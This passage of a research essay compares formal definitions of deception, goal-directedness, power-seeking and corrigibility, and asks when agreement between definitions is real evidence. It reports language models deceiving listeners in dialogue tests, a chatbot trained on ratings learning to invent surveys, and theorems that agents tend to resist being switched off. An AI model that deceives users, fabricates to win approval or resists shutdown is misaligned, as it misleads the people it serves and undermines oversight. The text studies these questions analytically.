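More strangely, the third clause can count a sincere mistake as deception. A seller who thinks a house is dry, but would have called it dry in any case, does not *believe* it is dry by the behavioural test. If the house is damp, the seller's mistake counts as deception.

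### Deception without intention

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines deception without referring to intention. It calls a signal deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the signaller, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the signaller's own. Elsewhere, the survey requires the receiver's belief to be false. The two versions differ when a liar is accidentally right. If a seller wrongly thinks a house is damp and convinces a buyer that it is dry, only the first version can classify this as deception.

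They also want to distinguish deception from *hallucination*, in which a model makes things up without any strategy. An invented answer counts as deception only if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does.

Biologists had already dropped intention from their definitions of deception, because many insects have evolved to mislead predators without intending anything. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a formal definition for signalling games, in which a sender who knows the state of the world signals to a receiver who doesn't. In his definition, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

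Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object to the details of Skyrms's test. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, so Skyrms's test implies that the observer has been misled, even though the observer has learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore count a signal as misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall.

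They also think Skyrms measures the sender's gain wrongly, by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and the sender would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But another signal would earn 12 and mislead nobody, so sending the misleading one may just be a mistake. They instead require a gain that explains why the sender keeps sending the signal, for instance because evolution or learning reinforces it. They don't require the receiver to lose, since that would rule out white lies. Martínez points out in *Deception as Cooperation* that theories like Skyrms's also classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

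Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, base their definition on the listener's loss:

regret = listener's expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward after hearing the speaker.

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can measure either how well the listener's decisions turn out or how accurate the listener's beliefs are, and these can conflict. Suppose a house is equally likely to be dry, slightly damp or ruined, and buying it is worth 10 if it is dry, 5 if slightly damp and −20 if ruined. The average is below zero, so the buyer would decline. The house is in fact slightly damp, but the seller calls it dry, and the buyer's probabilities for the three conditions become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The buyer's beliefs are now less accurate, but the buyer purchases the house and gains 5.

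In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) proves when this kind of conflict cannot arise. Suppose another message would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards the truth, reducing the probability of every false state by the same proportion, and would have changed the receiver's decision. Then the message sent leaves the receiver worse off than the other would have, whatever the receiver wants. Only messages of this kind do harm under every possible set of preferences. If there are only two possible states, every move towards the truth is straight, so the example of the slightly damp house needs a third state.

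In a user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 50 people rated how deceptive a speaker was in three kinds of conversation. For conversations about selling a house, the ratings correlated at 0.67 with regret about beliefs and 0.34 with regret about outcomes. A weighted combination of the two reached 0.70, but fitting the weights to people's ratings would tend to raise the correlation somewhat anyway.

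### Seven cases

In the first five cases below, a buyer thinks a house is 40% likely to be dry. Buying it is worth 10 if it is dry and −10 if it is damp, so without more information the buyer would decline. The house is actually damp. If someone the buyer trusts says it is dry, the buyer raises the probability to 80% and buys it.

- *Believed lie.* The seller knows about the damp and calls the house dry.
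- *Unbelieved lie.* The seller says the same, but the buyer ignores it.
- *Misleading truth.* The seller truthfully mentions that last year's survey found no damp, knowing that damp has appeared since.
- *Sincere error.* A faulty meter convinces an honest seller that the house is dry.
- *Lucky fabrication.* A chatbot with no information about the house invents a clean survey, and the buyer gives the answer a high rating.
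- *Poker bluff.* A player with a weak hand bets heavily. The bet makes a strong hand seem more likely, and an opponent who would have won folds.
- *War-game bluff.* The weak army defends.

| Case | Intention | Function | Signalling | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed lie | Yes: all clauses hold | Yes: all clauses hold | Yes: beliefs worsen and the seller gains | Yes: buyer loses 10 |
| Unbelieved lie | No: no false belief | No: no gain | No: beliefs don't move | No: no loss |
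| Misleading truth | Yes: seller doesn't believe the house is dry | Yes: buyer's belief conflicts with seller's | Yes: beliefs worsen and the seller gains | Yes: buyer loses 10 |
| Sincere error | No: seller believes it | No: their beliefs agree | No: the gain is an accident | Yes: buyer loses 10 |
| Lucky fabrication | No: approval was not the reason | No: no recurring strategy | No: the gain is an accident | Yes: buyer loses 10 |
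| Poker bluff | Yes: the bluffer intends the fold | Yes: the fold benefits the bluffer | Yes: beliefs worsen and the bluffer gains | Yes: opponent gives up a win |
| War-game bluff | Yes: the army intends to prevent an attack | Yes: holding off benefits the army | No: beliefs don't move | No: no loss |

Ward and colleagues give the verdicts on the war game and on the sincere error, in which a tennis umpire misjudges a ball. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to these cases. Regret is the only definition that counts the sincere error as deception, but Abdulhai and colleagues assume that the speaker observes the true state, so strictly speaking their model does not cover mistaken speakers.

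All four definitions treat a lie that nobody believes as a failed attempt to deceive. Sobel defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false given its accepted meaning, regardless of how the listener interprets it. An inflated letter of recommendation is therefore a lie even if every reader discounts it and nobody is deceived.

All four definitions also classify a poker bluff as deception, because none has a clause about rules or consent. Anyone who thinks a permitted bluff is not deception would have to add such a clause.

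The definitions disagree about the war game. Every army defends, so the enemy's probability that this one is strong stays at 0.9 when it defends, and the enemy holds off, as it would have anyway. The signalling and regret definitions compare the enemy's position before and after the signal. Nothing has changed, so they don't count defending as deceptive. Sobel rejects this baseline, partly because it could leave a sender no way to avoid deceiving, and instead compares the message with others the sender could have sent. On this view, defending is deceptive if the enemy would take a retreat as a sign of weakness. But the view also implies that telling only part of the truth can be deceptive when the sender could have told all of it.

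Animal mimicry raises the same problem. Females of one firefly species imitate the mating signal of another and eat the males that respond. Once the males' expectations have adjusted, the signal accurately indicates that one kind of female or the other is nearby. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that this was not deception, but their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposes a new account of what signals mean, on which the males are misled. A weak army that defends is also a mimic, so the "no" in the signalling column may result from a fault in the earlier account.

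### When fabrication becomes a habit

Suppose the chatbot's developers train it on buyers' ratings, and it learns to invent clean surveys routinely. Training reinforces the habit, so the gain is no longer an accident. The surveys are now deceptive under the signalling definition, and also under the functional definition if the chatbot has any information that conflicts with them. Nobody intended this, and the developers may regard it as an error. Chen and colleagues accept that mere indifference to the truth can have the functional features of deception if it reliably makes a model more popular.

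Whether the chatbot *intends* to win approval depends on what counts as the agent, as in the earlier dispute over the thermostat. If its ratings were guaranteed from now on, the finished chatbot might keep inventing surveys, which suggests that it does not invent them to win approval. But if the ratings had been guaranteed during training, it would probably never have learned to invent them. By that test, the chatbot and its training process together do intend to win approval. The third clause does not settle the matter, because a chatbot that would invent the same survey for any house does not believe the survey by the behavioural test, whether or not it is trying to mislead anyone.

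Ward and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tested whether GPT-4 intended an outcome by adding a sentence that guaranteed it to the prompt and seeing whether the answer changed. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended to get the user help. In another test, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, in which case it had no such intention. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real.

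They prove that intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by an agent's own beliefs and utilities, assuming the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They say it is unclear how far language models satisfy these assumptions.

### A test on language models

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, all now much less capable than the best models. Each model played a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a negotiator, and talked to another model playing a trusting listener. The researchers' preferred score, *belief misalignment*, is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are after the conversation than before, divided by the number of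 turns the speaker took. They used a language model to estimate those beliefs.

Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, and four other scores had correlations between 0.58 and 0.74. The score with the 0.74 correlation measures only how much the listener's beliefs changed, so a helpful truth scores the same as an equally persuasive lie. The case for belief misalignment is weaker because such a crude measure did nearly as well, and with 60 dialogues the difference could easily be due to chance.

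Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models deceived in about 26% of turns without being instructed to. This matches the average share of turns that a judge model labelled deceptive, with shares ranging from 12% for nutrition advice to 40% for negotiation. The 26% figure therefore seems to depend on what the judge model labels deceptive, not on belief misalignment.

Safety training had mixed effects. Instruction tuning raised the largest Llama model's belief misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house-selling task but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task. The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model to minimise belief misalignment when selling houses. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version.

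To judge deception by intention, one could rerun the conversations with a buyer who has already promised to visit, and again with houses of different sizes. If the model still calls a small house spacious after the promise, getting the visit was probably not its reason. If it calls every house spacious, it has no belief, in the behavioural sense, about the size of this one. A functional verdict would require evidence that misleading the buyer helps the seller. The training results are weak evidence of this, since the model trained to mislead less also earned a lower task reward (0.40 compared with 0.53), but other effects of the training could explain the drop.

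## Telling independent agreement from shared assumptions

Two definitions may agree because both have captured a real property, or because their authors started from the same assumptions. Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that goal-directedness is a single property, which a good definition could capture. If it is, two definitions will agree on a set of test cases with probability 0.9. If it isn't, two definitions built separately will agree with probability 0.2, and two built on the same assumptions will agree with probability 0.8. Once they have agreed, the chance that there is a single property is

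0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *q*),

where *q* is the probability of agreement without a single property.

| Origin of the two definitions | *q* | Chance of a single property if they agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built separately | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Unknown, with even odds of either | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Built on the same assumptions | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why it is worth checking where a definition came from. Agreement between separately built definitions multiplies the odds of a single property by 4.5, while agreement between related ones multiplies them by only 1.125. It would take thirteen agreements between related definitions to match one between separately built ones, even if each counted as independent evidence.

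A proof that two definitions are equivalent is valid no matter who wrote the definitions. The calculation instead concerns whether the definitions capture anything people cared about before they defined it. Computability had an equivalence proof, and Turing also reached his definition without knowing of the others.

### Why models that agree can still be wrong

Population biologists have argued about this problem since the 1960s, because every model of an ecosystem leaves out most of what happens in it. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this *robustness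 analysis*.

The standard example concerns predators and prey. In the simplest model that Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

*rb*/*m*,

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *b* is the rate at which predators turn food into offspring, and *m* is the death rate of the predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. If *r* falls from 1 to 0.8 and *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio falls by 43%, so the pesticide favours the prey. Limiting the food available to the prey destroys the endless cycles of the original model, but the pesticide still favours the prey. The same is true if predators can eat only so much.

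Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, quotes Charles Peirce's advice that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If three methods each give a wrong result one time in five, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a single shared flaw causes all their errors, that probability is 20%.

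Levins also described an agreement that came from such a flaw. Two different models implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. In the simpler model, a population *x* changes at the rate

*rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

where *K* is the population that the environment can support. A high *r* speeds up growth when the population is below *K*, as biologists intended. It also speeds up the crash when the population is above *K*, which nobody intended and which may not be true of real species. Levins traced both models' results to this side effect. The result can even reverse if one subtracts a term *px* for deaths from some other predator. With *K* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, the population settles at 50 when *r* is 1 and at 75 when *r* is 2.

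Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a general objection to robustness analysis in 1993. As Weisberg reconstructs it, a result all the models share must be true if at least one model is true. But biologists use robustness analysis when they know every model is false, and false models can agree on a falsehood. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins's models can't be independent, because the method requires them to share an assumption.

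Levins replied that biologists rely on observation twice, when they choose the shared assumption and when they test its predictions. Weisberg makes a more modest claim for the method. He says it identifies a conditional statement: if predators and prey limit each other in the way all the models assume, then, other things being equal, a pesticide will favour the prey. Someone still has to find out whether a particular lake meets the condition.

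### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new test should be judged by whether it rules out an explanation that earlier tests left open, not by whether it is independent of them. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollen to find out whether the grains' unusual shape caused the motion, and powdered minerals to find out whether the motion needed living matter. These experiments were alike in almost every respect, so if one misled him, the others probably did too. They were still worth doing because each ruled out a possible cause. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting, until the best remaining explanation was movement within the liquid itself.

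On Schupbach's account, a new result strengthens an explanation if that explanation predicts it and a surviving rival predicts the opposite. In the example from the start of this section, after two related definitions agree, the chance that they describe a single property is 0.53. If a third definition built on the same assumptions also agrees, the chance rises only to 0.56. If the third definition doesn't use those assumptions and still agrees, the chance rises to 0.84, because shared assumptions explain the agreement less well.

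Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, doubts that agreement between models works like agreement between instruments. If several scales from different manufacturers all show a person's weight as 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong. The person's weight causes the readings, so a weight of 300 pounds explains why they match. A fact about an ecosystem doesn't cause a model's conclusions in a comparable way, and the truth of a conclusion doesn't by itself explain why several false models imply it.

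A property affects how people define it only through their judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that a falling stone has no goal. If two groups learned these judgements from the same papers, agreement between their definitions adds little evidence that either is correct.

Schupbach applies the account to models as well as experiments. Harris replies in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) that explaining why models agree requires supposing both that the result is true and that the models are adequate for detecting it. He concludes that Schupbach's account does not cover models with incompatible assumptions about the same system. A similar difficulty arises for definitions. MEG and the adaptation test both find no goal-directedness in a mouse that moves at random, but they give different results for a lookup table that copies a planner. They can't both be right about a single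 property, so their agreement about the random mouse suggests at most that both handle easy cases.

Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals, which found 118 articles since 1990 in which researchers drew confidence from agreement between climate models. But modelling groups borrow code from one another and build on their own earlier versions. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same institution were grouped closely together, as were models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component. Twenty climate models that agree may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent checks.

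### Agreement by design

Some definitions agree because their authors set the same requirements. Levins wanted to measure a species' *niche breadth*, the range of resources it uses, and required that a species using *N* resources equally have a breadth of *N*. Two formulas meet all of Levins's requirements. If *p* is each resource's share, the first is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) and the second is 1/Σ *p*². Both give 2 for a species that divides its time equally between two resources. If it spends 90% of its time on one of them, the first gives 1.38 and the second 1.22. Levins wrote that neither was the true measure and recommended reporting both.

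Definitions of goal-directedness show the same pattern. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to be lowest for random behaviour and highest for uniquely optimal behaviour, and the capability-relative measure has similar fixed points, so the two are bound to agree about a random mouse and a perfect one. Only cases that those requirements don't settle, such as the careless mouse or the mouse with a weak nose, can test whether they measure the same thing.

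In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a requirement that few people who proposed these definitions have tried to meet. Tests of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely with each other than with tests of other traits, even tests that use the same method. A questionnaire about anxiety and one about anger, for example, might give similar scores just because some people answer yes to everything.

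*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* reports an agreement that looks weak by this standard. Xu and Rivera found that the policies their classifier rated as goal-directed tended to avoid staying in one state and to reach states with more exits. Turner and colleagues had associated the same features with power, and Xu and Rivera take the match as support for their measure. But goal-directedness and power-seeking differ, since an agent can single-mindedly pursue a state with no exits. Both projects also draw reward functions at random and study the policies that are optimal for them. Turner and colleagues proved that such policies tend to keep options open. A classifier trained to recognise these policies would probably learn those features whether or not it was detecting goals.

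Two other measures have trouble meeting Campbell and Fiske's second requirement. Abdulhai and colleagues' preferred score for deception matched people's ratings only slightly better than a score for how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, so the experiment barely distinguishes deception from persuasion. MEG for a known goal ranks better-than-chance policies in the same order as expected utility does, so it can't distinguish goal-directedness from success. The capability-relative measure does distinguish them, at least for the three mice that found the cheese equally often.

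### Who wrote the definitions

The next table traces the ancestry of ten definitions. A dash means that the definition does not depend on a particular philosophical account.

| Definition | Authors | Formalism | Philosophical source | Acknowledged influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli, Everitt | Causal influence diagrams | Dennett | Methods for inferring goals from behaviour |
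| Adaptation test | Kenton, Kumar, MacDermott, Everitt and others | Causal influence diagrams | Dennett; cybernetics | Earlier work on causal models |
| Capability-relative measure | Everitt, Gârbacea and others | Ratio of task scores | – | MEG, which it criticises |
| Shutdown instructability | Carey, Everitt | Causal influence diagrams | – | Soares and colleagues; Turner; Dennis |
| Deception with intention | Ward, Toni, Belardinelli | Causal games | Accounts of deception and intention | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on intention |
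| Agents and devices | Orseau, McGill, Legg | Bayesian comparison | Dennett | Methods for inferring goals from behaviour |
| Ratio of policy probabilities | Xu, Rivera | Markov decision processes | Dennett | Orseau; Kosoy; Turner |
| Optimality for an imagined environment | McGregor, timorl, Virgo | Input–output processes | Dennett | Biehl and Virgo |
| POWER | Turner, Smith and others | Markov decision processes | Bostrom | Omohundro on AI drives |
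| Devaluation test | Adams, Dickinson | Experiments on rats | – | Theories of animal learning |

Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the first four definitions. He also co-wrote *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which supplies the exact test of intention for the deception definition. Matt MacDermott co-wrote that paper as well as *Discovering Agents* and the paper on MEG. Francesco Belardinelli co-wrote the MEG paper and the deception definition. These five definitions cover three properties, but they come from one small network of people, and four of them use closely related causal diagrams.

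Five of the definitions, including some with no authors in common, draw on Dennett's intentional stance, but this shared source has not produced agreement. MacDermott and colleagues and Orseau and colleagues took from Dennett the idea of comparing how well different descriptions predict behaviour. McGregor and colleagues, who worked at different institutions and used different mathematics, took from him the idea that many descriptions of a system as an agent may be equally available. They doubt that behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents at all.

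The theorems about power have fewer independent sources. Thorstad notes that most of them extend Turner and colleagues' model, and names Benson-Tilsen and Soares as the exception. Their model of regions and resources is different, but both groups set out to formalise Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's informal argument that agents with many different goals would want resources and would resist being switched off. If that argument left something out, such as a concern for other people that limits how far an agent will go, both models could leave it out too. Thorstad's main objection to the argument is that it leaves out something of this kind.

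The strongest result for corrigibility is that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance combined, but its history makes it weak evidence that the two ideas were discovered separately. Carey and Everitt set out to test Turner and Dennis's conjectures that the ideas were linked, and they thank Dennis, Nate Soares and James Fox, who co-wrote MEG, for comments. The two sides of the equivalence also share a term, because vigilance appears in both the list of allowed changes and the definition of the agent. None of this affects the proof, but it means that Carey and Everitt were looking for a connection and adjusted the terms until there was one.

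### Rats and causal diagrams

The devaluation test for animals and the adaptation test are the best candidates for separate discovery of the same idea. Under both, a system counts as goal-directed if its behaviour would change when the consequences of that behaviour, or their value, changed. Adams and Dickinson published their devaluation experiment in 1981, four decades before *Discovering Agents*, so any borrowing must have gone from psychology to AI. The two papers share no authors. *Discovering Agents* relates its definition to Dennett, cybernetics and decision theory, and does not give experiments on rats as a main source.

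The two fields are indirectly connected. Kenton and colleagues' example of an actor and a critic comes from reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn from reward, which grew partly out of theories of animal learning. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan in turn used reinforcement learning to model when animals act from habit and when they act for a goal. Both fields also start from the everyday idea of doing one thing in order to get another. If this common background raises the probability of agreement when there is no single property from 0.2 to 0.4, then the probability of a single property, given agreement, would be 0.69, which is between the figures for separate and related definitions.

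The tests do not fully agree either, because some of the rats given amphetamine failed the devaluation test but adapted once pressing produced the food again.

In Schupbach's terms, the resemblance rules out the explanation that researchers connect goals with adaptation only because they work together and draw the same diagrams. It does not rule out a second explanation, that psychologists and computer scientists may both have formalised an everyday idea that combines several things, such as knowing what an action leads to and being able to learn a new action. The amphetamine experiment gives this second explanation some support because it separated those two abilities.

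### The case for shared tools

One could answer that these comparisons require a common formalism. Carey and Everitt say their model let researchers compare proposed algorithms for human control side by side for the first time. Without it, nobody could have proved that an aligned agent may still be obstructive. Levins also needed models with something in common, and on Schupbach's account two experiments can be alike in nearly every respect as long as they differ in the one that matters.

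This is a good argument for translating definitions into a common language, but a weaker one for writing them in that language from the start. Church and Turing each chose their own notation, and the proof of equivalence came afterwards. If they had both begun with the λ-calculus, the proof would have been easier and Gödel would have had less reason to be persuaded. Translation can also lose something important if the target language has no way to express it. For example, the adaptation test cannot find any agents if it is redrawn without mechanism variables.

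Shared tools don't guarantee agreement either. Everitt is an author of three of the definitions of goal-directedness, and those definitions still disagree about the mouse that always runs from the cheese. In the opening example, disagreement between related definitions lowers the chance of a single property from 0.5 to 0.33. But that calculation assumes all three were meant to capture one property. Everitt and colleagues designed the capability-relative measure, unlike the other two, to separate effort from ability, so some of the disagreement may reflect a change of aim.

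### Checks that researchers could run

The easiest check is to group related definitions using the papers' public author lists, acknowledgements and citations, and then count groups instead of papers. The ten definitions in the table form about five groups: the network around Everitt, the comparisons of agents with non-agents by Orseau and by Xu and Rivera, McGregor and colleagues' work on interpretation, Turner's work on power, and the animal experiments. Acknowledgements can reveal connections that author lists miss. Xu and Rivera's, for example, show that their project was mentored by Richard Ngo, who has also written about what makes a system goal-directed.

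Translating into a notation that neither team chose takes more work, but it can expose terms that both sides of an equivalence rely on, as the non-obstruction theorem relies on vigilance. A team that can't complete the translation will at least learn what is missing.

A third check is to drop one shared assumption at a time. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* gives two rules for interpreting the outcome. Deriving a result from a new combination of assumptions should raise confidence in each of them as a source of the result. Deriving the result without an assumption should lower confidence that the assumption was needed. The second rule is necessary because a valid proof stays valid when an irrelevant premise is added, so the first rule alone could raise confidence in premises that contribute nothing to the result.

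Orzack and Sober, joined by McLoone, objected in 2025 that a valid derivation is a tautology, and that learning a tautology can't raise the probability of anything. Lehtinen answers that this would be right for people who already knew everything that follows from their assumptions, but real modellers don't, so they can learn from a new proof which assumptions matter.

The power theorems pass one such test. Turner and colleagues first proved that *optimal* policies tend to keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli then derived a similar tendency for a much wider class of decision procedures, so the result does not depend on optimality. By Lehtinen's rules, we should now be more suspicious of the remaining assumptions, especially the practice of counting every reshuffling of an agent's goals equally, which Thorstad criticizes.

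MEG does worse without the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. An agent with no preference between a short life and a long one got a low MEG score when the long life offered more coins, although it always took the most coins available. Agreement between MEG and other measures that use a single utility function may therefore depend on that shared assumption.

Outsiders could also write the test cases. Authors tend to choose examples that their own definition handles well, and most of the hard cases for goal-directedness came from critics or other fields: Scheffler's cat at an empty mousehole, Rajcic and Søgaard's black hole, and the rats that had received amphetamine. A psychologist or an engineer who had not seen the formulas could write twenty cases and record the expected verdicts before anyone calculated a score. Following Campbell and Fiske, they should vary a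 different trait in some of the cases, such as ability or luck, while keeping goal-directedness the same. A definition whose score changes across those cases is also measuring something other than goal-directedness.

The most expensive check is to have separate teams formalise the same brief. A funder could give Soares and colleagues' four criteria for corrigibility to a group of control engineers, a group of economists and a group of philosophers, and ask them not to confer or read the existing definitions until they had finished. The brief would still be a shared assumption, so some teams should get a version reworded by someone who disagrees with parts of the original.

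The same experiment could replace the invented probabilities at the start of this section with measured ones. An organiser would give some teams a brief for a property that probably isn't a single thing, such as a random mixture of traits. The rate at which those teams' definitions agreed would be an estimate of *q* for separately built definitions. Repeating the exercise with teams that shared a formalism would give an estimate of *q* for related definitions.
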